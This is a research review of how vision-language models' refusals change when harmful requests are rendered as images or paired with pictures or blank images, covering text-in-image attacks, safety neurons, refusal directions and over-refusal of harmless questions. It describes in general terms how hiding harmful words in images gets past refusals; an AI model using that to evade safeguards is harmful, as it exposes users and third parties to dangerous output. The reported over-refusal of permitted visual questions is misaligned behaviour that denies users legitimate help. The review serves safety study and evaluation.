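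A request can also be split between text and image. In *Text2VLM*, Downer, Craven and colleagues (2025) built software that moves the harmful words of a typed prompt into an image and leaves the rest typed. They tested two sizes each of the open models LLaVA 1.6 and VILA 1.5 on requests about cyberattacks, misuse of code tools, hate speech and medical harm. All four models refused less often when the harmful words were in an image. The drop was largest for medical requests, which the models had often refused in typed form. The models had refused some of the typed cyberattack and hate speech requests so rarely that their refusal rates could not fall much further.

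The models also understood requests less well when key words were moved into the image. On a control set of harmless questions, they understood nearly all the typed versions but noticeably fewer of the image versions. Misunderstanding can lower the refusal rate without any loss of caution. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 typed harmful requests and answers the other 40. If it misreads 40 of the 100 at random when key words are in an image, it will refuse about 36, answer about 24 and give irrelevant replies to the rest. Refusals fall from 60 to 36 and harmful answers from 40 to 24, but the model still refuses 60% of the requests it understands.

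Downer and colleagues found that refusals fell even among the requests that the models understood, so misreading doesn't fully explain the drop. But the requests a model can still understand may be shorter or simpler than the others, which makes the comparison imperfect. In a human check of 80 prompts, the conversion software had also left at least one harmful phrase in the typed part of 25% of them. This probably made the two versions more alike and understated the effect.

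### Warning the model in advance

Developers sometimes try to make a model safer with an instruction rather than more training. Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safe in Its Own Words*, tested this on three models that write out their reasoning before answering. They told each model that the request was harmful and that it should refuse. They compared typed requests with the same requests inside an image, using 100 samples from FigStep, the benchmark of harmful requests in rendered text.

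| Model, with the safety instruction | Harmful answers, typed (%) | Harmful answers, in an image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT | 0.0 | 51.5 |
| R1-OneVision | 25.3 | 39.2 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 2.0 | 21.0 |

Without the warning instruction, LLaVA-CoT gave harmful answers to 55.6% of typed requests and 70.1% of requests in images. With it, those rates fell to 0% and 51.5%. The gap between typed requests and images grew from 14.5 to 51.5 points because the instruction reduced harmful answers to typed requests much more.

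LLaVA-CoT's result needs some caution because the two conditions differ in how the model reasons as well as in where the request appears. The typed requests came without an image, and the model does not use its multimodal reasoning mode without one. The other two models also did worse with images, though R1-OneVision's 14-point gap is only about twice its standard error, assuming the two sets of answers are independent.

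Yousaf and colleagues then tried five other instructions on LLaVA-CoT and R1-OneVision. One told the model to treat words in an image exactly as if the user had typed them. The lowest rates of harmful answers were still 25.2% for LLaVA-CoT and 22.9% for R1-OneVision, and no single instruction worked reliably on both.

### Naming an object or showing it

Most photographs that people upload show objects rather than sentences. In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese*, Noe, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) used pairs of prompts in which one version names an object in text and the other uses the word "this" with a picture of the object. In some prompts the user asks whether they may do something dangerous, and in others the user says they are about to do it.

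The team tested five models on 80 prompts of each kind. Two native speakers rated every answer, and a third settled disagreements. The scale separates unsafe answers from safe ones, and useful safe answers from useless safe ones.

Averaged over all five models, about 10.7% of answers were unsafe both with and without images, but good, usable answers fell from about 67% without images to 48% with them. The open models in particular tended to give a proper warning about a danger described in words but a curt or irrelevant reply to a picture of the same danger. A test that counted only unsafe answers would have missed this change.

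Noe and colleagues found a significant rise in unsafe answers for only one model, Gemini-3-Flash. They used McNemar's test, which takes the prompts whose verdict changed between the typed and image versions and compares how many changed in each direction. Gemini gave five unsafe answers with images. Even if all five had been safe in the typed version and no prompt had changed the other way, the exact two-sided test would give a p-value of 2 × (1/2)^5 = 0.0625, just above the usual 5% threshold. The reported significance must therefore depend on an approximate or one-sided version of the test, and the evidence for the rise is weak.

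The samples were also small enough that a real increase of a few points in the other models would probably have gone undetected. GPT-5's results are incomplete as well. A content filter blocked some of its prompts, and its percentages imply that the team could rate only 63 of its 80 answers to prompts with images.

The raters also recorded whether each model had recognised the picture. In 38 cases it clearly had not. Of those answers, 25 were safe but useless, 4 were safe and useful, and 9 (24%) were unsafe, sometimes because the model recommended a different dangerous act from the one the user had asked about. About 9% of the other answers were unsafe. InternVL3 made nearly half of the misreadings and was also the least safe model overall, so the misreadings may not have caused the difference.

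When used as automatic judges without a reference answer, GPT-4o and Gemini-3-Flash detected only 24% to 34% of the unsafe answers that people had identified. If GPT-4o missed a similar share in Derner and Batistič's seven-language test, the true rates of unsafe answers there are higher than the table shows.

*CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi et al., 2026) tested 13 models on questions paired with images and on text-only versions, in which a language model had merged each image and question into a single sentence. With the images, safety scores were 0.2 to 13.8 points lower for 12 of the models and 4.7 points higher for the other. All 13 also gave fewer normal answers to harmless requests when these came with an image. A model that had only become less cautious should have answered more of them, so the images seem to have made most of the models worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

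The Japanese results show no such overall loss of safety, but the scoring may explain this. Liu and colleagues' judge gives credit for refusing the harmful request, so it may count an irrelevant reply as a failure, while the Japanese raters would count it as safe.

### Why the two designs disagree

Van Doren and Ford's paired prompts often differ in more than the presence of an image. In one pair, the typed version asks for private information about a named celebrity, while the other shows a photograph and refers to the person in it. A model given the photograph can fail to provide the information because it does not recognise the face or because its developer trained it not to identify people, and neither reason applies to the typed version. In another pair, the typed version states claims that the other version shows only in the picture.

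The average over such pairs also mixes several kinds of image. In 211 of the 363 scenarios, the harmful request remains in the typed text and the picture is harmless. These scenarios mostly test whether adding a picture makes the model more or less likely to refuse, an effect that Zhang and colleagues isolate with blank images. Only the 89 scenarios with text inside the image resemble the converted tests. This mixing matters because Li and colleagues found that harmful words in an image drew more refusals than harmful pictures did.

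The effect of switching to images also depends on how often the typed requests succeed. The red teamers wrote prompts to get past a model's defences, and the typed versions succeeded 35% of the time on average, so images could raise or lower the rate. Derner and Batistič used direct requests, and GPT-4.1-mini handled all but 1% of the typed ones safely, so images could hardly lower its failure rate. The only clear fall in their table was for Llama 4 Scout in English, which had the highest starting rate.

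Prompts converted to images keep the same wording, but they also test how well the model reads and reasons from an image. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, gave seven models ordinary questions as typed text and as images. Changing only the font could shift accuracy by up to 38 points. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) found an average gap of 15.2 points between knowledge questions typed as text and those shown as images, but large, clear text nearly closed it. A safety result from one font and size may therefore not hold for another.

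Reading errors are only part of the problem. On school mathematics, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 93.6% with typed questions and 30.7% with images of the same questions. When Sun and colleagues had it transcribe the image and then answer its own transcript as typed text, it scored 94.8%. It could evidently read the questions but did not work through them properly when they came as pictures. Most of the models they tested wrote answers 8.6 to 85 times shorter when given images, and skipped the step-by-step reasoning.

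Shorter answers could make a model appear more or less safe in a test. A model that skips its reasoning may fail to notice that a request is harmful, but a brief reply also contains less usable detail. Pictures of objects add another difficulty. In *TokenSwap* (2026), replacing words with pictures of what they describe reduced accuracy much more than replacing them with images of the words themselves.

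Sun and colleagues' transcription step would also be a useful control in safety tests. A tester could ask a model to transcribe a harmful request from an image, then submit the transcript as a new typed request. If the transcript is accurate and the model refuses it but answers the same request in the image, misreading is unlikely to explain the difference.

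## Whether refusal depends on the text or the image: a test of ten models

Moving a request from typed text into an image changes both the text and the image, so either change could cause a drop in refusals. Li and colleagues varied the two separately in ten models and concluded that refusal depends mainly on the typed text. Their results support this for plainly harmful or plainly harmless requests, but when the text asks about the image, the image's content can strongly affect whether the model refuses.

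### Twenty-four versions of each request

The test uses 472 harmful intents, 370 from MM-SafetyBench and 102 from HarmBench, a collection of harmful typed requests. It combines each intent with three typed queries and eight image conditions, which gives 24 versions per intent and about 11,300 prompts per model.

The direct query states the harmful request. The unrelated query is a harmless question from Dolly, a public set of ordinary instructions. The steps query always uses the same neutral wording to ask how to do the activity shown in the image. Of the images, the harmless photograph shows a random everyday scene, the harmful picture illustrates the intent behind the harmful request, and the rendered text states that request in words.

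The six models adapted from text-only systems are Qwen2.5-VL-7B, three sizes of Qwen3-VL and two of InternVL3.5. The four natively multimodal models are Gemma-4-31B, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking and two editions of Qwen3.5-9B. For harmful queries, the judge model counts explicit refusals, warnings without harmful detail and generic non-answers as refusals.

The table shows refusal rates for the direct query in six of the ten models, in percent.

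| Model | No image | Harmful image | Harmless photo | Blank image | Rendered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 76.9 | 90.9 | 85.2 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 95.6 | 99.3 | 95.6 | 88.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 91.5 | 94.2 | 91.2 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 98.1 | 98.9 | 98.3 | 97.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 98.2 | 98.8 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 67.8 | 77.3 | 71.8 | 67.8 |

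On average, the ten models refused 92.6% of requests without an image and 90.9% with a harmful image. Five of the models refused more than 90% of direct requests in every image condition.

The average combines increases and decreases in individual models' refusal rates. With a harmful image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate fell by 13.8 points, or about 65 of the 472 requests. In about half of the cases where the model switched to answering, it mentioned the image first. Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate rose by 10 points, and a blank image had exactly the same effect.

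Li and colleagues found no consistent ordering of the image conditions across models, but in their results nine of the ten models refused fewer direct requests with the harmful image than with the harmless photograph. Gemma refused the same share with both. The average difference is 4.1 points. Several of the gaps are too small to mean much individually, and six of the ten models come from the Qwen family, so they are not independent evidence.

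This difference may be due more to the image's relevance than to its harmfulness. The harmful image illustrates the request, while the photograph is unrelated to it. A matching image might make the request look like an ordinary question about an image, or an unrelated photograph might confuse the model into not answering, which counts as a refusal.

### Harmful pictures beside harmless questions

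With the unrelated query, the ten models refused an average of 2.6% of questions without an image, 4.6% with a blank image, 13.9% with a harmless photograph and 18.0% with a harmful image. Compared with no image, a harmless photograph therefore raised the refusal rate by about 11 points and a harmful image raised it by about 15. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused at almost the same rate with either kind of picture (18.4% and 18.6%).

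Rendered text raised the average refusal rate to 29.2%. It drew more refusals than a harmful image did in eight of the ten models; the exceptions were the two editions of Qwen3.5-9B. Li and colleagues think the models read the words in the picture and respond to them much as they would to typed text.

A low refusal rate for harmful images does not show that a model has failed to recognise the danger. If someone attaches a picture of a weapon and asks for the capital of France, the model should answer "Paris". A model that recognises the weapon and one that ignores the picture would both pass this part of the test.

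The steps query can distinguish them, because the model must explain what the image shows to answer it. The table gives refusal rates in percent for the same six models.

| Model | Unrelated query, harmful image | Unrelated query, rendered text | Steps query, harmful image | Steps query, rendered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18.6 | 32.1 | 62.1 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 41.6 | 59.9 | 56.3 | 72.3 |
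| InternVL3.5-8B | 5.5 | 19.4 | 57.8 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 17.5 | 10.6 | 93.4 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 17.4 | 32.1 | 89.1 | 99.5 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 3.5 | 11.7 | 10.4 | 61.7 |

With the same harmful images, Qwen3.5-9B refused 17.5% of unrelated questions but 93.4% of steps questions. The steps question always uses the same harmless text, so any danger must come from the image. Nine of the ten models refused at least half of the steps questions with harmful images.

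The paper's tables give no refusal rate for harmless photographs with the steps query, so the models could have refused in some of these cases because of the wording or simply because there was a picture. That seems unlikely to explain rates near 90%, but it makes the lower rates harder to interpret.

All ten models refused more often when the steps query came with rendered text instead of a harmful image. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that refusal depends on text, even when the text is inside a picture. But rendered text also states the harmful request in full, while a picture of a scene may not show what the user wants to do. A fair comparison would use pictures that convey the intent to people as clearly as the written request does. GLM, which refused 10.4% of queries with harmful images and 61.7% of those with rendered text, is the best candidate for a model that recognises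 harmful text but misses danger in pictures.

### From "mostly the text" to "not the image"

The choice of requests biases the test towards the typed text. Li and colleagues started with 992 suitable intents and kept the 472 that at least eight of the ten models had refused as plain text. This guarantees an average text-only refusal rate of at least 80%. It also removes many of the borderline requests, on which models disagree and an image could more easily change the outcome. The team acknowledges that its conclusions apply only to requests most models already refuse.

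The typed queries also differ far more than the images do. Without an image, average refusal rises from 2.6% for an unrelated question to 92.6% for a direct harmful request. Even effects that matter in practice, such as the 14-point drop in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, would look minor beside that 90-point difference. Zhang and colleagues call the conclusion incorrect because a blank image alone clearly changed refusal in 17 of the 22 model settings they tested.

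A separate experiment confirms that wording strongly affects refusal. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, gave five models harmful images from the HADES benchmark, first with an openly harmful instruction and then with a neutral one. With the neutral instruction, refusals fell from 94.7% to 62.0% in Qwen3-VL-8B and from 89.4% to 17.2% in Molmo2, an open model. The images were the same, so the change in wording must have caused the drop. But Qwen3-VL-8B still refused most of the neutral prompts, in which only the image conveyed the harm.

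The evidence is consistent with models inferring the user's intent from the text and what an answer would involve from the image. On this reading, the image matters little when the typed request is openly harmful or unrelated to the picture, but a lot when the request uses phrases like "this activity" or "the object shown", as many ordinary questions about photographs do.

### Text and visual safety inside the model

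Li and colleagues also searched each model for individual units (single numbers computed inside the network) that affect how likely the model is to start refusing. For typed requests, they confirmed between 48 and 130 such units per model, an average of 88, or less than 0.01% of the total.

When the team interfered with these units, refusal of direct requests fell by an average of 43 points across the image conditions. The drop was 87 points in Qwen3-VL-2B but only 8 in Qwen3.5-9B, so text refusal depends heavily on these units in some models and only a little in others. Scores on general knowledge tests barely changed.

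The same search using harmful images and the steps query found between 0 and 9 units per model. Their influence mostly disappeared on images from other sources. More than 80% of the harmful images in the search came from one dataset, so these units may respond to features of those particular pictures.

With the steps query, interfering with the text units also lowered the average refusal rate for harmful images from about 65% to 46%. Refusing harmful images therefore seems to depend partly on the units that handle typed requests. The remaining refusals depend on something the search did not find.

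Li and colleagues then looked at directions, which are patterns of change across many units at once. For text, five directions accounted for nearly all the measurable effect, while for images the effect kept growing as they included more, up to 50. They conclude that visual safety is spread over many more dimensions than text safety.

This result is less secure than the unit counts. The paper reports a comparison with random directions for only one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In that model, 50 chosen directions lowered refusals of harmful images by 53 points and 50 random ones lowered them by 25, a difference of 28. A single chosen direction lowered them by 30 points and a single random one by 5, a difference of 25. Subtracting the random effect is only a rough correction, but it suggests that one direction captures most of the effect that chance does not explain. For text, the effect of up to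 100 chosen directions never exceeded that of random ones by more than 5 points, so its early levelling-off is also weak evidence.

Li and colleagues report the same contrast between text and images in adapted and natively multimodal models. The unit counts partly support this. The two editions of Qwen3.5-9B had 9 and 8 visual units, and Gemma had none even though it refused more than 90% of the harmful images in the search. GLM also had none, but it refused only 5.7% of those images, which left almost no refusals to trace. The team could measure visual directions in only four models, all Qwen models adapted from text backbones, so it is unknown whether visual safety also takes many directions in natively multimodal models.

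### Why other searches found shared units

Two other teams found more overlap between text and visual safety. In *SafeNexus*, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied two models and identified units in each that respond to harmful text, images and audio. On one benchmark of text with images, disrupting these shared units raised the attack success rate from 29.7% to 52.1% in one model and from 33.7% to 50.5% in the other. Disrupting the same number of random units raised it by about one percentage point.

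Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, found that the safety units for different languages overlapped moderately, as did those for dangers in text and in images. One of their models was Qwen3-VL-8B, in which Li and colleagues had found just three visual units. When the danger was mainly in the image, disrupting the units Shi and colleagues identified raised the attack success rate from 30.7% to 51.2%.

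The selection rules probably explain much of the difference. Both of these teams selected the 3% of units in each layer that mattered most for harmful inputs, then excluded those that also ranked highly for harmless ones. Li and colleagues required each unit to pass a statistical test individually. If visual safety depends on many units that each contribute a little, the broader selection will include many of them, but almost none will pass the individual test.

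The searches also used different prompts. Li and colleagues paired every harmful image with the same neutral question, while Yu and colleagues used jailbreak prompts that combine text and images. In the second search, a unit that responds to suspicious wording could therefore look like an image-safety unit. The neutral question makes it easier to attribute a unit's response to the image, but it is only one of the many things people ask about pictures.

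### Refusal directions learned from text

D'Incà and colleagues approached the question from the other side, by testing whether something learned only from text could make models refuse harmful images. They recorded a model's internal state, a long list of numbers, for typed requests that it refused and for others that it accepted. The textual refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

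refusal direction = average state when refusing − average state when accepting

They then strengthened this direction while models captioned images. In most layers, the change made models refuse harmful images more often than harmless ones, even though the direction came from typed requests alone. But it also caused over-refusal. At one layer of Gemma 3, it made the model refuse 96.4% of harmless images.

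This happened because image inputs, harmless or not, pushed the model's state towards refusal. The team estimated this effect with randomly coloured images and subtracted it. Harmful and harmless images then separated much better along the direction. The method, MARS, strengthens refusal only when the corrected state leans towards refusal.

The table shows how often models refused to caption images before and after the team applied MARS, in percent.

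| Model | Harmful images, before | Harmful images, after | Harmless images, before | Harmless images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 | 43.3 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2 | 68.1 | 0.1 | 7.3 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2 | 70.4 | 0.5 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2 | 78.5 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9 | 51.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Without the correction for general image effects, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of harmless images. MARS lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures, from 50.8% to 38.2%. The other four models kept their scores.

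These refusal rates show whether the text direction can distinguish harmful images from harmless ones, and after the correction it evidently can. The rates don't directly measure safety. A model that describes a violent photograph may be helping a journalist or a content moderator, so the low starting rates aren't necessarily failures.

### Whether the two studies agree

D'Incà and colleagues conclude that text and images share safety-related structure, while Li and colleagues emphasise how differently the two are organised. Much of this conflict disappears when directions are distinguished from individual units. Suppose that a harmful image raises the activations of 4,000 units by 0.01 each. A search for individual units would find nothing because no single change is large enough to stand out, but a direction that adds up all the activations would easily detect the total rise of 40.

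The experiments also differ in what they tested. D'Incà and colleagues show that strengthening a text direction can make a model refuse harmful images, but not that the model normally relies on that direction to refuse them. Li and colleagues tested what refusals normally rely on, and their text units accounted for some refusals of harmful images but not most.

A third study suggests that the overlap is partial. In *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences...*, Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) compared a refusal direction learned from text with the average change in a model's state when an image accompanies the request. They used cosine similarity, which is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones. Across three layers in each of five models, the similarity averaged 0.35, and all 15 values were positive. That is far above chance, but a cosine of 0.35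 means that the text direction accounts for only about 12% of the squared length of the image shift.

The two main studies disagree about how much text alone can achieve. Li and colleagues argue that developers will probably need to train safety directly on visual representations, because safety on text does not reliably extend to images. D'Incà and colleagues obtained large gains without any harmful images. But with MARS, Qwen3.5 still failed to refuse almost half of the harmful images and Gemma 3 more than half, so text data may be a good starting point but not enough.

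### When instructions suppress visual answers

Typed text can also stop a model from answering harmless questions about an image. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, asked three models ordinary questions about pictures, with and without an instruction to be safe and cautious and to answer only when the evidence was clearly visible. The table shows the percentage of questions the models declined to answer, in samples of 2,000 from each of three benchmarks.

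| Model | VQAv2, default → cautious | GQA, default → cautious | POPE, default → cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0 → 32 | 0 → 28 | 0 → 56 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 0 → 13 | 0 → 3 | 0 → 4 |
| Phi-3-Vision | 7 → 44 | 4 → 40 | 6 → 36 |

In one case, Qwen3-VL normally answered that a bus was on the street, but answered "Not visible" for the same picture and question after the cautious instruction.

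To test whether the image still influenced the models when they refused, Gupta and Chakraborty blurred it heavily and measured the change in the score of the reply's first word. The score changed, which shows that the image affected the reply. This does not prove that the model still had the right answer available, because the first word was often part of the refusal.

A second experiment tested this more directly by weakening the internal signal associated with declining to answer. On VQAv2, a set of everyday visual questions, Qwen3-VL's refusal rate fell from 32% to 9%. Correct answers rose from 63% to 81%, and wrong answers from 5% to 10%. Most of the additional answers were therefore correct, which supports the claim that the model had been declining questions about things it could see.

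The results on POPE, which asks whether an object is in the picture, are less convincing. Qwen3-VL almost stopped declining to answer, but its correct answers rose by 27 percentage points and its wrong answers by 30, which is about what guessing "yes" or "no" would achieve. Phi-3-Vision did much better, with correct answers rising from 55% to 85% and wrong ones falling from 9% to 5%.

The paper calls this "safety-induced abstention", although its instruction concerns weak evidence rather than harmful requests. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, tested the two kinds of instruction separately in three models, using harmless questions that the models could not answer from the image. Telling the models to refuse when evidence was lacking raised refusals by 19 to 45 points. Telling them to refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones normally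 changed refusals by between −2 and +13 points. The effect that Gupta and Chakraborty found is therefore probably due mostly to the instruction about weak evidence.

Suresh and colleagues also labelled the reason for each refusal as missing visual evidence, safety, or unclear. The same labels would help explain why models in the ten-model test refused more questions when they were paired with unrelated, harmless photographs. Some of those models may have refused because the picture did not contain the answer, which would mean they had misunderstood the question rather than acted out of caution about harm.

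Moving the evidence instruction from before the question to after it also changed how often models refused. Refusals rose by 15 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B but fell by about 8 points in both sizes of InternVL3. A refusal rate measured with one prompt layout may not hold for another, even with the same words and image.

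## How a blank image changes refusal: a test of 17 models

The ten-model test included a blank image as only one of eight image conditions. Zhang and colleagues built an experiment around it because a blank image shows nothing harmful or relevant. If attaching one changes how often a model refuses, the picture's content can't be the reason. The team found a clear change in 17 of 22 model settings. Some models refused harmless requests that they had answered without the image, and others answered harmful requests that they had refused without it.

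### Five forms of each request

The team ran 17 open models from nine families on its own hardware. Five of the models have a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out its thinking before it answers. The team tested these five with the mode off and on, which brought the total to 22 settings.

The 1,319 harmless and 655 harmful requests all come from one English benchmark, *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024). Cui, Chiang and colleagues had a language model write harmful requests and then rewrite them as harmless ones that still sound risky. Three other models voted on whether each rewritten request was safe. The 1,319 harmless requests are a hard subset, each refused by at least three large text models of the time.

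Cui and colleagues estimate that at most about 2% of the requests that passed the vote were actually harmful. The hard subset probably contains a larger share, because models refuse harmful requests more often. A few of the "wrong" refusals may therefore be correct. Such mislabeled requests can't explain a difference between input forms, since every form uses the same requests.

None of the requests mentions an image. Each model received every request in five forms: alone, with a plain white image, with one fixed photograph, with one of twenty everyday photographs, and with a long passage of neutral filler text instead of an image. Gemma-4-31B judged the answers.

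### Sensitivity and threshold

Models that refuse more harmful requests usually refuse more harmless ones too. Across 32 text models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between the two refusal rates. Signal detection theory, used earlier to compare LLaVA with its backbones, gives separate measures of how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones and how readily it refuses requests in general.

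Suppose a model gives every request a danger score and refuses any that score above a fixed threshold. The scores of harmless requests form a bell curve, and the scores of harmful requests form another of the same width with a higher centre. The distance between the two centres is the sensitivity, d′. The threshold, c, is measured from the midpoint between them. Lowering the threshold makes the model refuse more requests of both kinds.

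Nobody observes these scores, but the refusal rates are enough to work out both numbers. Let H be the share of harmful requests refused and F the share of harmless requests refused. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

shift = c without the image − c with the image

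A positive shift means the image made the model refuse more often. Before applying z, Zhang and colleagues add half a refusal to each count and one request to each total, because a rate of exactly 0% or 100% would give an infinite value.

Take Qwen3-VL-2B, the smallest model in its family. Without an image it refused 90.1% of harmful requests and 40.0% of harmless ones. After the small correction, these rates convert to 1.28 and −0.25, which gives:

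c = −½ × (1.28 − 0.25) = −0.52

d′ = 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53

With the blank image it refused 96.8% and 74.1%, which convert to 1.84 and 0.65:

c = −½ × (1.84 + 0.65) = −1.25

d′ = 1.84 − 0.65 = 1.19

The shift is 1.25 − 0.52 = +0.73, so the model became much stricter. Sensitivity also fell by 0.34, so the model became somewhat worse at telling the two kinds of request apart. Most of the change comes from the threshold. If the threshold had shifted by the same amount with no loss of sensitivity, the model would have refused about 68% of the harmless requests, close to the 74% it did refuse.

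### Ten stricter settings and seven looser ones

The table gives refusal rates in percent for ten of the 22 settings.

| Setting | Harmful, text only | Harmful, blank image | Harmless, text only | Harmless, blank image | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 71.0 | 89.2 | 5.8 | 23.0 | +0.76 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | 90.1 | 96.8 | 40.0 | 74.1 | +0.73 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 96.9 | 98.5 | 50.3 | 77.6 | +0.52 |
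| LLaVA-1.5 7B Mixed | 87.2 | 95.4 | 56.8 | 71.9 | +0.48 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 97.1 | 97.9 | 40.6 | 42.5 | +0.09 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | 99.2 | 99.1 | 87.4 | 83.9 | −0.11 (unclear) |
| Pixtral-12B | 48.2 | 23.8 | 3.6 | 4.2 | −0.29 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 97.5 | 93.4 | 50.8 | 27.8 | −0.54 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B Clean | 61.8 | 29.3 | 20.9 | 4.8 | −0.85 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, reasoning on | 90.7 | 71.0 | 22.9 | 3.0 | −0.95 |

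Zhang and colleagues call a shift clear when its 95% interval excludes zero. The blank image made ten settings clearly stricter and seven clearly looser. With 22 comparisons, about one would pass that test by chance. With wider intervals that allow for this, all but the smallest shift, Qwen3-VL-32B's, remain clear, which leaves 16. A second judge, Llama 3 70B, found 18 clear shifts. Sixteen settings shifted clearly under both judges, and each shifted in the same direction under both.

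The blank image changed LLaVA's Clean checkpoint almost entirely by loosening its threshold for refusing. Its refusal rate fell by 32.5 percentage points on harmful requests and 16.1 points on harmless ones, while its sensitivity stayed at about 1.1. The loss of safety may be smaller than 32.5 points, because the judge recorded whether the model refused, not whether its answer was harmful.

A shifted threshold describes some settings better than others. In Pixtral-12B, refusals of harmful requests halved while refusals of harmless ones barely changed, so the model mostly lost sensitivity, the ability to tell the two apart. Sensitivity clearly fell in eight of the 22 settings, clearly rose in three and did not clearly change in eleven.

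The formulas also assume two bell curves of equal width, which may be wrong. As a check that doesn't rely on this assumption, the team counted the requests in each set that switched between answered and refused. In Qwen3-VL-2B, about 12 harmless requests went from answered to refused for every one that went the other way. In all 14 settings where the change was clear for both sets of requests, the two sets moved in the same direction.

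A blank image seems able to change a model's caution about as much as an explicit instruction to refuse unsafe requests. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) used the same formulas on 13 models with typed requests and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Prompts that prioritized refusing unsafe requests lowered the threshold by an average of 0.25 compared with prompts that prioritized direct answers. The blank image moved the threshold by an average of 0.42, ignoring direction. The comparison is rough because the models and requests differ.

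### Why direction is hard to predict

The two 8B editions of Qwen3-VL refused text-only requests at almost identical rates. With a blank image attached, the Instruct edition refused 77.6% of the harmless requests and the Thinking edition refused 27.8%. Testing both on text alone would not reveal this 50-point gap.

Reasoning doesn't generally explain the difference. InternVL3.5-8B became looser with reasoning off and slightly stricter with it on, but both editions of Kimi-VL became stricter.

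The two LLaVA checkpoints are a better clue because they differ mainly in whether their visual training included VLGuard's refusals. The blank image made the checkpoint trained without those refusals refuse less, and the one trained with them refuse more. According to Zhang and colleagues, *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* had already reported that a white image raises refusals after VLGuard tuning. A model that has seen many refusals next to images may learn to associate images with refusing. Ordinary visual training, in which nearly every image comes with a helpful answer, could teach a model to associate images with answering. This is a guess based on one pair of checkpoints, and the team does not explain why the image shifts refusals in one direction or the other.

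### Photographs and filler text

Photographs mostly had the same effect as the blank image, which suggests that the white canvas itself did not cause the shift. Across the 22 settings, the shift from one photograph correlated at 0.97 with the shift from the blank image, and its average size was almost identical. In a second run on 17 settings, the team also varied the size and number of blank images. Among the 15 of these settings with a clear original shift, no image reversed the direction.

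The correlation has some exceptions that matter for safety. A blank image had no clear effect on GLM-4.6V-Flash with reasoning off, but the twenty photographs lowered its refusals of harmful requests from 79.8% to 61.5%. MiMo-VL with reasoning off showed the opposite pattern. It refused 93.9% of harmful requests as text, 87.5% with the single photograph and only 69.6% with the blank image. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the shift comes from an image being present and not from what it shows. That describes the direction of the shift well, but in a few models the image's content considerably changes how large the shift is.

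An image also makes the input longer, and models can behave differently on long inputs. The second run therefore included filler text with as many tokens as the image. The table gives the threshold shifts.

| Setting | Blank image | Four small blank images | Filler text of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | +0.74 | +0.72 | −0.01 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct | +0.63 | +1.24 | +0.20 |
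| Gemma-3-12B | +0.65 | not run | +0.85 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash, reasoning on | −0.56 | −0.54 | +0.41 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, reasoning off | −0.86 | −1.26 | −0.73 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, reasoning on | −0.99 | −1.15 | −0.19 |

In 11 of the 15 settings with a clear shift, filler text moved the threshold much less than the image did or moved it in the opposite direction. In the other four, which include Gemma-3-12B and MiMo-VL with reasoning off, filler text moved it about as far as the image or further, so the extra length could explain the whole effect. Length can't explain the effect in Qwen3-VL-2B, where an image of 194 tokens had the same effect as one of 770.

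### Where the image acts inside the model

The image could change how a model understands the request, or it could change only what the model does next. The order of the input helps distinguish these possibilities, because a language model processes its input from left to right and the vectors at each position don't depend on anything that comes later. In 19 of the 22 settings, the image came after the request, so the model's internal representation of the request was exactly the same with and without the image. The threshold still shifted clearly in 14 of those 19 settings.

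Zhang and colleagues then blocked every position after the image from drawing on the image's vectors, but left those vectors in place. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct refused 46 of 100 harmless requests without the image, 82 with it and 55 with the image blocked. MiMo-VL's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 93.9% to 67.9% with the image and rose to 96.0% with the block. The two LLaVA checkpoints partly recovered. The change in Kimi-VL was too small to be clear.

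Blocking the image did not fully restore text-only behavior. MiMo-VL refused harmless requests 10 percentage points more often with the blocked image than with no image. The blocked image could not influence the answer, so the difference must have come from the block itself or the changed positions of later tokens.
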